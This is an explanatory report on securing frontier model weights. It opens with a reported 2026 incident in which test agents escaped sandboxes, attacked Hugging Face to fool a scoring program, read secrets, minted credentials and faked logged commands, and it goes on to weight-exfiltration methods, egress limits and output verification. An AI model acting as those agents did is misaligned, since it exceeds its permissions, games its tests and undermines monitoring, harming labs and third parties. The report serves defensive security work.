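An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a command line or web browser to work through a task. Labs use many agents for programming and research, and they test new ones by letting them try to break into computer systems. An agent might take model weights because of something it learned in training or because an attacker gave it instructions. It would already be on the lab's network, as a human insider is.

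Security specialists had begun planning for this before the events of July 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should work on. Studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Still, OpenAI's experience suggests that this priority was justified.

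OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The two models most involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. To measure the models' full abilities, the company ran them without its usual safeguards and let some reason for far longer than customers can. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible.

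Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Starting in May, agents found that they could use it to leave messages for one another. They also found flaws in the service, some previously unknown, that let them send requests to the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after agents crashed it through heavy use, but within days agents found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet.

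According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated then sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. By OpenAI's account, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised process to high-level control in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

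The events most relevant to weight theft came afterwards, on OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw to break out of their isolated environment and take control of the machine it ran on. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model created a new administrator credential for itself from key material that earlier agents had left behind.

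There is no public evidence that the agents took any model's weights. OpenAI reported no such loss and said the incident had not affected its products or customer data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the compromised cluster as supporting the company's virtual machine environments, and a cluster of that kind need not store weights. But OpenAI has not explicitly ruled out that the agents could have reached weights, or said whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to them. Wijk and colleagues' investigation can't settle this because it did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

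The agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is better evidence of what such agents can do than of any wish to take weights. They used methods from at least five of RAND's nine categories. They ran unauthorised code, used exposed credentials, forged access tokens and exploited poorly protected services. They also replaced a trusted software image in a shared store with their own, though OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it. Someone who wanted the weights could use similar agents to attack a lab from outside, and OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents this way.

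A frontier model would have been harder to move than the data the agents took. One of their larger recorded downloads was a 731-megabyte file, and a two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times as large. But the response on 19 July was slow enough to leave time for copying a model of that size. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, agents read the secrets about two hours and 40 minutes later, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A connection carrying 0.8 gigabits a second, which is not unusually fast for a company, could have moved two terabytes between the alert and the first shutdowns.

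OpenAI had earlier warnings. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking tests and let the tests continue. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Staff who expect a test to involve hacking can easily mistake a real attack for part of it, so a lab needs to decide beforehand which actions will stop a test.

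OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against new behaviour.

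An agent's records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI kept separate records of the real commands. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators writes that the fakes they found were small and fairly obvious tests, but that more extensive ones might be harder to detect. To know whether an agent has copied weights, a lab therefore needs records from the storage system and the network, kept where agents can't alter them.

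The agents were also open to persuasion. One hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. An attacker who could place text where a lab's agents would read it, such as in a shared file, might get some of them to cooperate without compromising any employee. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Narrow permissions are a useful second defence, because an agent that can't read the weights can't hand them over, even if it is persuaded to try.

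A commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. The company had blocked direct connections but left an indirect one through the shared software service, because some tasks needed packages. Putting the packages on each test machine in advance would have closed that route, though it would have been less convenient. Complete isolation would not work for every task, since some research requires agents to use the web or work together.

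Early versions need this care more than released ones. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Tests of dangerous abilities often leave these out. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

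An agent could also misuse a model's weights without moving them out of the lab. Cotra predicted in August 2026 that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", a hidden and lasting operation on the company's own computers. This is a personal forecast, and the agents in July were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. If the forecast is right, limits on outgoing data would not be enough, because nothing large would need to leave. The lab would also have to account for what its chips were running and investigate any work that no employee had started.

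## Reducing copies and access during training

Even a lab that guards its main storage well can lose a model through a forgotten copy or an account that was never closed. To reduce both risks, a lab can take six steps in order: list every copy of the model, delete the copies it doesn't need, move the rest to a few dedicated systems, let people work with the model without being able to copy its weights, require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and keep reviewing who has access and how they use it. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, RAND describes gathering the copies into a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other protections.

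RAND's SL2 and SL3 security benchmarks cover most of this work. SL2 should stop most lone professional hackers. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 extends protection to insiders and criminal syndicates. Reviewers reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so even leading labs may lack some protections against their own staff.

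### Listing every copy

A useful inventory records what each copy contains, where it is stored, who owns it, why it exists, which people and programs can read it, and the date by which the owner must justify keeping it.

Under SL2, a lab may have untracked copies on its internal network, but it must encrypt every copy and keep it on a server, never on a laptop. It must either block copies that break these rules or search for them regularly. This mainly stops opportunists, who might steal a laptop or come across an exposed file. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the company Gladstone AI had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Under SL3, staff can't make extra copies at will, which also hinders insiders.

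A search for files identical to known weights will miss copies that someone has rounded, split up or encrypted again. A lab will catch more copies if its training software adds every file to the inventory when saving it, and searches then look for any large file that isn't in the inventory.

### Deleting what nobody needs

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per weight. A full checkpoint also holds the data that the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) needs to resume training. With the common optimiser Adam, this can mean storing a more precise four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages for each weight. These add 12 TB, bringing the full checkpoint to 14 TB.

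Suppose the lab saves a full checkpoint every six hours for 90 days. Once a week it copies the weights to a research cluster, where three teams each fine-tune a variant: one to follow instructions, one to write code and one to be helpful-only. Each team saves its variant four times during fine-tuning and sends the last version to a separate testing cluster.

| Source of copies | Copies made | Size of each | Total | Copies left under a deletion rule | Total left |
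|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from pretraining | 360 | 14 TB | 5,040 TB | 3 | 42 TB |
| Weekly weights on the research cluster | 12 | 2 TB | 24 TB | 12 | 24 TB |
| Fine-tuned variants | 144 | 2 TB | 288 TB | 3 | 6 TB |
| Variants on the testing cluster | 36 | 2 TB | 72 TB | 0 | 0 TB |
| All | 552 | | 5,424 TB | 18 | 72 TB |

Under the deletion rule, the lab keeps the three latest full checkpoints, the weekly weights and the three newest variants. It also tests variants on the research cluster instead of copying them elsewhere. Together, these changes remove 534 of the 552 copies, free nearly 99 per cent of the storage and cut the number of helpful-only files from 60 to one.

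Cutting 360 checkpoints to three reduces the risk of theft by much less than 99 per cent, because a thief needs only one copy. If all the checkpoints are in the same storage system, deleting most of them does little against someone who already controls that system. Emptying the testing cluster helps more, because it leaves attackers one fewer system to steal from. Deletion is therefore most useful against intruders and insiders who can reach only secondary storage, such as old project folders.

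RAND's storage measures for SL2 and SL3 include no schedule for deleting checkpoints, so a lab has to set its own. Deletion often fails because copies remain in backups. If the lab encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including copies it has forgotten. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

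Labs can also delete too much. Researchers who discover a fault late may want to return to a checkpoint that no longer exists. They could restart from the weekly weights, but without the optimiser's running averages, training would be less stable at first. Keeping one full checkpoint a month would guard against this. Each would take up 14 TB, which is little compared with the 5,352 TB saved.

### Moving the rest to a few dedicated systems

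Under SL3, the lab keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production. The machines that hold weights or encryption keys don't run anything less secure, and the lab doesn't share them with other organisations. SL2 already includes strong encryption, a separate key management system, and physical security keys for logging in. Together these measures stop a hacker who has only an employee's password or has broken into an ordinary office computer.

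Centralising the weights also makes the central system a better target. An administrator who controls both the storage and the keys could take all the weights, so a lab can give control of each to a different person. The SL3 benchmark includes two independent layers of security, so that a single flaw is not enough to let an attacker steal the weights.

Ordinary chips need weights unencrypted in memory, so encrypting stored files does not protect weights in use. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by using hardware to shield a running program's data from the rest of the machine and its operator. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security. RAND includes it only from SL4, and only when available, so a lab at SL3 still has to trust whoever administers its training machines.

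### Working without copying the weights

SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to access the weights. Under SL3, even authorised users can't read any copy directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three alternatives to direct read access.

The first is a set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. A tester sends text and gets text back. A trusted researcher who fine-tunes the model gets two more functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the results from its last layer. The other takes gradients (numbers that show how those results should change) and passes them back through the model to the input. These let the researcher try new training methods while the weights stay on the server.

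Certification is difficult because a function that looks harmless may reveal the weights if it is called repeatedly. For example, if a function returns any single weight on request, a program can call it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting users run the model with any loss function they choose, because an engineer could design one that reveals the weights.

The second alternative lets researchers run any code in a secure environment that tightly limits how much data can leave. RAND would limit this access to 100 people. The third is a room with an isolated computer or network, where up to 50 people can work freely with the weights but can't bring electronic devices in or out. This is the most flexible option, but it costs more and is harder to expand.

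These interfaces stop most insiders from copying a file directly, and they also restrict a hacker using an insider's account. They fail if the interface code has a flaw or if engineers keep an older, unmonitored access route for convenience. To limit flaws, RAND recommends keeping the code short and using as little outside software as possible.

Many existing tools don't fit any of the three arrangements. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, requires full access to the weights. A lab has to rebuild these tools or send their users to the isolated room. Some of the burden therefore falls on researchers trying to make models safer.

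The same limits make sense for AI agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), writing about government agencies and contractors, argue that organisations should treat AI models with authorised access as insider risks. An agent that repairs training code rarely needs to read the weights, so its account shouldn't have permission to do so.

### Requiring approval and reviewing access

Some tasks require a full copy, such as setting up a new data centre. Under SL3, several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and no more than 20 people can make one. Changes to security-sensitive code need two people's approval. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they go ahead. RAND accepts that this may cause significant delay. SL2 has no comparable rule and relies on secure logins and records.

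Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for a lone insider or a hacker who controls one account, but how much harder depends on how carefully approvers check requests. Suppose a dishonest employee needs approval from a randomly chosen colleague, and one colleague in a hundred would collude. The employee succeeds 1 per cent of the time if the other colleagues catch every bad request, and about 11 per cent of the time if they miss a tenth of them. In the second case, inattention is a bigger problem than collusion. A lab can reduce inattention by keeping requests rare and showing the approver exactly which file will go where and why.

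Approval also fails if people can get around it. RAND warns in particular about features that force a change through and about direct access to the underlying files. A lab will sometimes need an emergency override, but using it should alert people outside the team.

Under SL2, the lab records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit, and frequently removes permissions that people no longer need. Under SL3, staff also regularly read a sample of the records, and software looks for unusual activity. Permissions lapse unless someone renews them, which closes forgotten accounts that a hacker or former employee could use. Logging alone does not stop a theft, and a patient insider may copy data slowly enough to look normal. Reviews work better when the other steps have already reduced the number of people and legitimate copies to check.

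### Screening, separating and monitoring staff

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) think the case shows the need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. A hidden microphone could have captured research plans or passwords read aloud, but not a model's weights.

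RAND's SL3 programme begins with background checks on all employees. Those with access to weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. Screening can expose a false identity or an undisclosed connection. People using false identities have sought jobs at Anthropic, according to the company's stock market filing, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). According to the filing, states and competitors could also put pressure on staff after they join. A check at hiring can't prevent that, and a well-prepared agent with a clean record might pass every check.

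Colleagues may notice warning signs that screening misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only people who were caught, and behaviour can seem more suspicious in hindsight. But it supports RAND's advice to train staff in what to report and make reporting easy. RAND also recommends telling employees that the lab monitors their use of the weights, since this may deter some from theft.

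*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also suggests software that flags unusual behaviour by a user or device. For protection against states, it adds compulsory holidays and job rotation. Someone filling in may notice a hidden account or odd routine that the usual employee has been concealing.

Separating teams limits the damage any one person can do. For example, the team that runs pretraining doesn't need the helpful-only model, and the people who test that model don't need the pretraining checkpoints. Labs can also separate teams physically. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and that at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its Superintelligence Lab works.

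The labs are also hiring people with intelligence experience. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024.

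OpenAI's figure rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). One of its senior investigator jobs requires eight years' experience and an American security clearance, and pays up to $500,000 before shares and bonuses. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for three years' experience in a similar role. The hiring shows that both companies take insider threats more seriously than before, but it doesn't show whether they have become better at catching insiders.

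### Proposals for vetting researchers, and objections

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching the depth of a background check to the harm a person's access could cause. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts with certain countries. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would have their finances and foreign ties examined, in checks modelled on those for government clearances, and would continue to be vetted afterwards.

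A lab may need government help with the deepest background checks, since it can't search intelligence files. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* says that a 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, including help with vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a five-part national programme to protect AI systems from top state operations, and one part is personnel security.

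The sharpest dispute is over whether to restrict access by nationality. According to Just Security, administration officials considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a ban would disrupt the labs it was meant to protect and could send researchers to competitors, including China. In June 2026, export controls on two Anthropic models led the company to cut off its foreign employees' access to the models for more than two weeks.

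Nationality is also a poor test of loyalty. Two spies RAND cites, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of American military intelligence, were American citizens in agencies that vet their staff. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead, which is fairer and probably more useful. But questions about foreign contacts will still affect people with family abroad the most, so a lab needs to distinguish ordinary family ties from evidence that someone is being pressured.

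Deep vetting also intrudes on people's private lives. Huxiu reports suggestions that labs examine employees' social lives and finances, and even use lie detectors. California law requires an employer who commissions an outside investigation to disclose its scope, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

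Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for certain AI jobs. Either change would make vetting easier, but someone could lose a job because of a mistake they had no chance to correct. An independent appeal to a reviewer who can see the secret evidence would reduce that risk.

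Objections to intrusive checks are easier to meet if a lab limits access first. RAND's SL3 caps three groups at 20, 50 and 100 people, for a total of at most 170. A lab could reserve its most intrusive checks for some or all of these people, and anyone who refused the checks could be offered a job without access to the weights. This would hurt recruitment much less than checking every researcher the same way.

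### Outside testers, cloud providers and contractors

Under SL2, the security team reviews every new supplier. The stricter SL3 bars outside services from accessing the weights and requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to have security as good as the lab's. This protects against attackers who find a supplier easier to break into than the lab.

Access is hardest to limit when a cloud provider owns the machines that hold the weights. RAND allows a lab to use a cloud provider at SL3 if the lab has a dedicated network and doesn't share machines with other customers. The lab can also keep control of the encryption keys. Some of the provider's staff will still have physical access to the machines, so the lab has to know who they are and how the provider vets them.

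The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model show why labs should let outside testers query a model without giving them its weights. The lab can also give each tester a named account that expires on a set date. Testers who need to study the weights can work in the lab's isolated room. This gives the lab more control over its examiners, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what the testers can examine and publish.

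Contractors without access to a model can still be a risk. According to Huxiu, testers looking for flaws in a third-party system used by Anthropic reached meeting notes and salary data within 12 hours. Meeting notes can reveal how a lab trains its models, and salary data might help a recruiter choose whom to approach.

### Research insights are harder to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and concluded that insights are much harder to protect than weights. Labs can keep weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist at once in code, documents, messages and several people's memories. Deleting checkpoints and capping data transfers doesn't stop someone from explaining an insight in a short conversation.

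The report lists 44 ways to steal insights. It added six of these specifically for insight theft, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting an employee to reveal information in conversation. Workshop participants considered human spying and careless talk the most serious threat. The report also warns that an AI coding assistant with broad access could reveal one team's secrets to another.

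The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people know a complete method. At the second of the report's five levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal lists and technical barriers, and the fourth separates compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Compartments conflict with ordinary research, which often advances when people combine ideas from different teams.

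A lab that secures only its weights can therefore still lose its lead. The report estimates that from 2012 to 2023, better methods roughly tripled the effectiveness of each unit of computing power every year. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of techniques could match a model with a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. Protecting the weights first still makes sense against misuse, but it protects much less against a state with its own labs and chips.

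Neglecting the weights would also be a mistake, since they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights more heavily than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

### The cost in slower research

The best public evidence on how much security measures burden labs is expert opinion rather than measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two lowest levels of protection for insights to impose little burden, the third to bring noticeable constraints, and the top two to reshape how a lab works by limiting travel, remote work and communication. The experts they consulted disagreed strongly about whether the most burdensome measures were worthwhile, but both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would impose a heavy burden.

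Protecting weights should disrupt research less, because most staff never need to read the files. In the trillion-weight example, only the 12 weekly transfers to the research cluster would need approval under the deletion rule. If two people spent 15 minutes on each, approvals would take six hours of staff time over three months, plus any waiting. Building safe interfaces would take far more time, especially for researchers whose tools need full access.

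A lab can begin by listing its copies and deleting those it doesn't need, which saves storage and requires few changes to daily work. It can then build interfaces for the most common tasks before removing direct access. If it removes access first, researchers with deadlines will ask for exceptions or make unofficial copies, and the list will soon be inaccurate.

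## Slowing and detecting the removal of weights

An intruder may reach a system that holds weights even after a lab has reduced the number of copies and tightened access. The intruder then has to get a very large file out without anyone noticing. The lab can make this much slower by limiting how much data leaves the system, and it can check outgoing data for hidden pieces of the model.

### How an egress limit works

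An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It determines the shortest time in which anyone could send a file out over the network:

time = size / rate

For a trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits, the formula gives these times:

| Cap on outgoing data | Shortest time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
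| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

A lab can base its cap on how long it takes to notice and stop a theft. When agents broke into OpenAI's research computers in July 2026, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. Sending out 2 TB at 100 megabits a second would take eight times that long. A lab that might need a month to notice a theft would need a cap of about 6 megabits a second, or lower for a safety margin.

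The cap has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the lab allowed each server to send 1 megabit a second, together they could send 10 gigabits a second, enough to remove the whole model in 27 minutes.

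Compression weakens limits on outgoing data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller and cut the transfer from months to days, although the team measured the 16-fold figure on a model with only 1.5 billion weights. A lab should therefore set its cap well below what the full file size suggests.

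A slow transfer also gives the lab more chances to notice it. In a simple model that Brown and colleagues use, the lab has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a transfer lasting T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5 per cent, a 44-hour transfer would go undetected 91 per cent of the time, and a 185-day transfer would go undetected less than once in 10,000 times. The second figure is too optimistic, because a monitoring system that misses a quiet transfer one day will probably miss it the next. The extra time helps more if the lab also uses it to run new kinds of searches.

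Delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. Open-weight models are only about seven months behind, so a released model that took 185 days to steal would have lost most of its lead before the thief could run it. A model the lab had not yet released would keep more of its value.

Egress limits do little to protect small secrets. Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone who already has an encrypted backup of a model needs only the key, which is tiny. A lab therefore has to put its backups behind the same egress limit and keep the keys in hardware that never releases them. The limit also doesn't stop anyone from walking out with a disk, so the lab still needs locked rooms and control over what people connect to its machines.

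### Why the period before release favours the defender

A public AI service can't have a very low cap on outgoing data, because it has to send answers to its customers. These services often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to Rinberg and colleagues. At 400 gigabytes a day, normal traffic could carry 2 terabytes in five days.

An unreleased model has no customers to serve. During pretraining, the cluster needs to send out little more than measurements of training progress, so the lab can set a very low cap on outgoing data. Once staff start using the model, the cap has to leave room for its answers, which take up about four bytes per token of text.

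| Tokens the internal service sends out each day | Data sent out each day | Time for that traffic to add up to 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 gigabytes | 500 days |
| 10 billion | 40 gigabytes | 50 days |
| 100 billion | 400 gigabytes | 5 days |

A billion tokens a day would give each of 1,000 employees a million tokens, far more than anyone could read. AI agents can use much more. If 10,000 agents each wrote continuously at 102 tokens a second, the speed in Nvidia's benchmark, they would produce about 88 billion tokens a day. A lab that uses an unreleased model this heavily loses most of the advantage of having no customers.

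A lab can slow the removal of weights by keeping most of the model's output inside the security boundary that protects them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need large amounts of data inside that boundary, combining results before sending them out, and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. If nine tenths of the tokens were reasoning, removing it would cut the output leaving the boundary from 100 billion tokens a day to 10 billion, and raise the minimum time needed to remove the weights from five days to 50. The programs that check this reasoning for signs of trouble would then have to run inside the boundary too.

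Another suggestion is for the protected model to send out only plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would run. This would greatly reduce outgoing traffic, but the lab would lose some of the benefit of its best model, especially in programming, where much of the value is in the details.

After release, a lab can still apply the stricter limits to any version that the public doesn't use. The base model, the helpful-only model and old checkpoints can stay on machines with a low cap while the released model runs on others.

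### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of its own rules, called ASL-3, and announced egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary, and as more experimental than the other measures it highlights from more than 100 new controls.

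The company expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove a model before the company detected the attempt. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. The document gives no rates, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would have taken.

To impose the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and it reported that this had the immediate benefit of helping it detect and respond to attacks. Any lab would need to find these connections first, since it can't cap one it doesn't know about. Anthropic also planned to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. This is especially important for an egress limit, because a single exempt connection may be fast enough to carry the whole model.

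The ASL-3 rules aren't meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving both the egress limits and its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The company also thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the egress limits as preparation for that.

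### Checking that outputs are genuine

An egress limit restricts how much data leaves, but not what the data contains. An intruder who controls the server running a model could hide pieces of the weights in answers that read naturally, a practice called steganography, so filters that look for strange text won't reliably catch it. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model should have produced those exact answers.

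The check is possible because a computer's random choices are repeatable. The software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should pick the same tokens again.

The lab logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its software. A separate verification server checks a random sample of the logged answers. It runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass to get the token probabilities at every position. It can then use the seed to repeat the random choice at each position and compare the result with the token the service sent. If an account or a machine produces too many mismatches, security staff investigate.

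Some mismatches have innocent causes. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the software picks. The team sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that about 95 per cent of the points in the answers had only one continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B running on the team's own system, the figure was 99.8 per cent. A lab's internal service could come closer to 99.8 per cent if the lab tightly controlled its hardware and workload.

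The verification server therefore estimates how likely rounding differences alone were to produce each token. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can use only tokens that the server would accept. If it would accept A tokens at some position, the attacker can hide at most log₂ A bits there, which is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two, and three bits for eight.

Without any check, each token could carry about 16 bits, so 100 tokens could carry about 1,600. In its experiments, the team found near-ties at roughly two of every 100 positions. If the server accepted either of two tokens at those two positions and only one token at the rest, the attacker could hide only two bits in the 100 tokens.

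The real detector was less precise. On one model, it gave about 0.1 per cent of genuine tokens the worst possible score. The team therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token is among the model's highest-ranked choices, for example its top eight. A token that fails only the first test counts as suspicious, and one that fails both counts as dangerous. This reduced false alarms without letting an attacker hide much more data.

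Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chats. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the tokens could otherwise have carried, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. For the service that sends 100 billion tokens a day, at 16 bits each, the minimum time would rise from 10 days to about 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

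False alarms could still be a problem at this scale. The paper gives their rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Even at the lower rate, checking 100 billion tokens would produce 10 million false alarms. Staff could look only for patterns, such as one machine with far more mismatches than the others. The paper leaves each lab to decide how to combine the scores, because the right method depends on whether an attacker concentrates the hidden data or spreads it thinly.

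Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once. The lab can also check only a random sample. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such message. Sampling therefore makes a long theft risky for the thief. But the 200-fold bound applies only to the answers that the lab checks, so guaranteeing it for all traffic would require checking every answer, ideally before sending it.

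The method also assumes that an attacker can't alter the logs, the seeds or the verification server, or predict which answers the lab will check. It assumes too that the weights can leave only through the model's answers, so it does nothing about signals hidden in the timing of replies, copies taken through a developer's account or a backup, or physical theft. It can't detect distillation either, because the answers a distiller collects are genuine.

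The check would also miss a model that hid information in its own answers, since the trusted copy would produce the same answers. This is a serious gap for a lab worried about misaligned agents. The lab has to prevent such leaks earlier, by making sure that no agent can read the weights.

An internal service has fewer users than a public one, so the lab could check a larger share of its answers. But researchers change their models and software often, and the verification server needs a matching trusted version each time. The main tests used a standard way of generating text, and some faster methods would need a modified check. Results were slightly worse with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, and agents' records are often much longer. A lab could start with the internal assistant that most staff use, because it changes less often than experimental models.

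### Confidential computing, hardware limits and isolated storage

An intruder with full control of a server can read anything in its memory and switch off any limit enforced by its software. The lab therefore needs protections that still work when a server is compromised. RAND places confidential computing, hardware-enforced limits on output and isolated storage at SL4, the level that should stop most standard operations by leading states.

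Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is calculating with them, in what RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls a secure enclave. Thiergart and colleagues describe how this should work for AI accelerators. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. Another computer can use this signed record, called an attestation, to confirm that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. The lab sends the chip sensitive data only after this check. The chip blocks the server from reading its memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation, and encrypts the result before the server can access it, so an administrator of the server would see only encrypted data.

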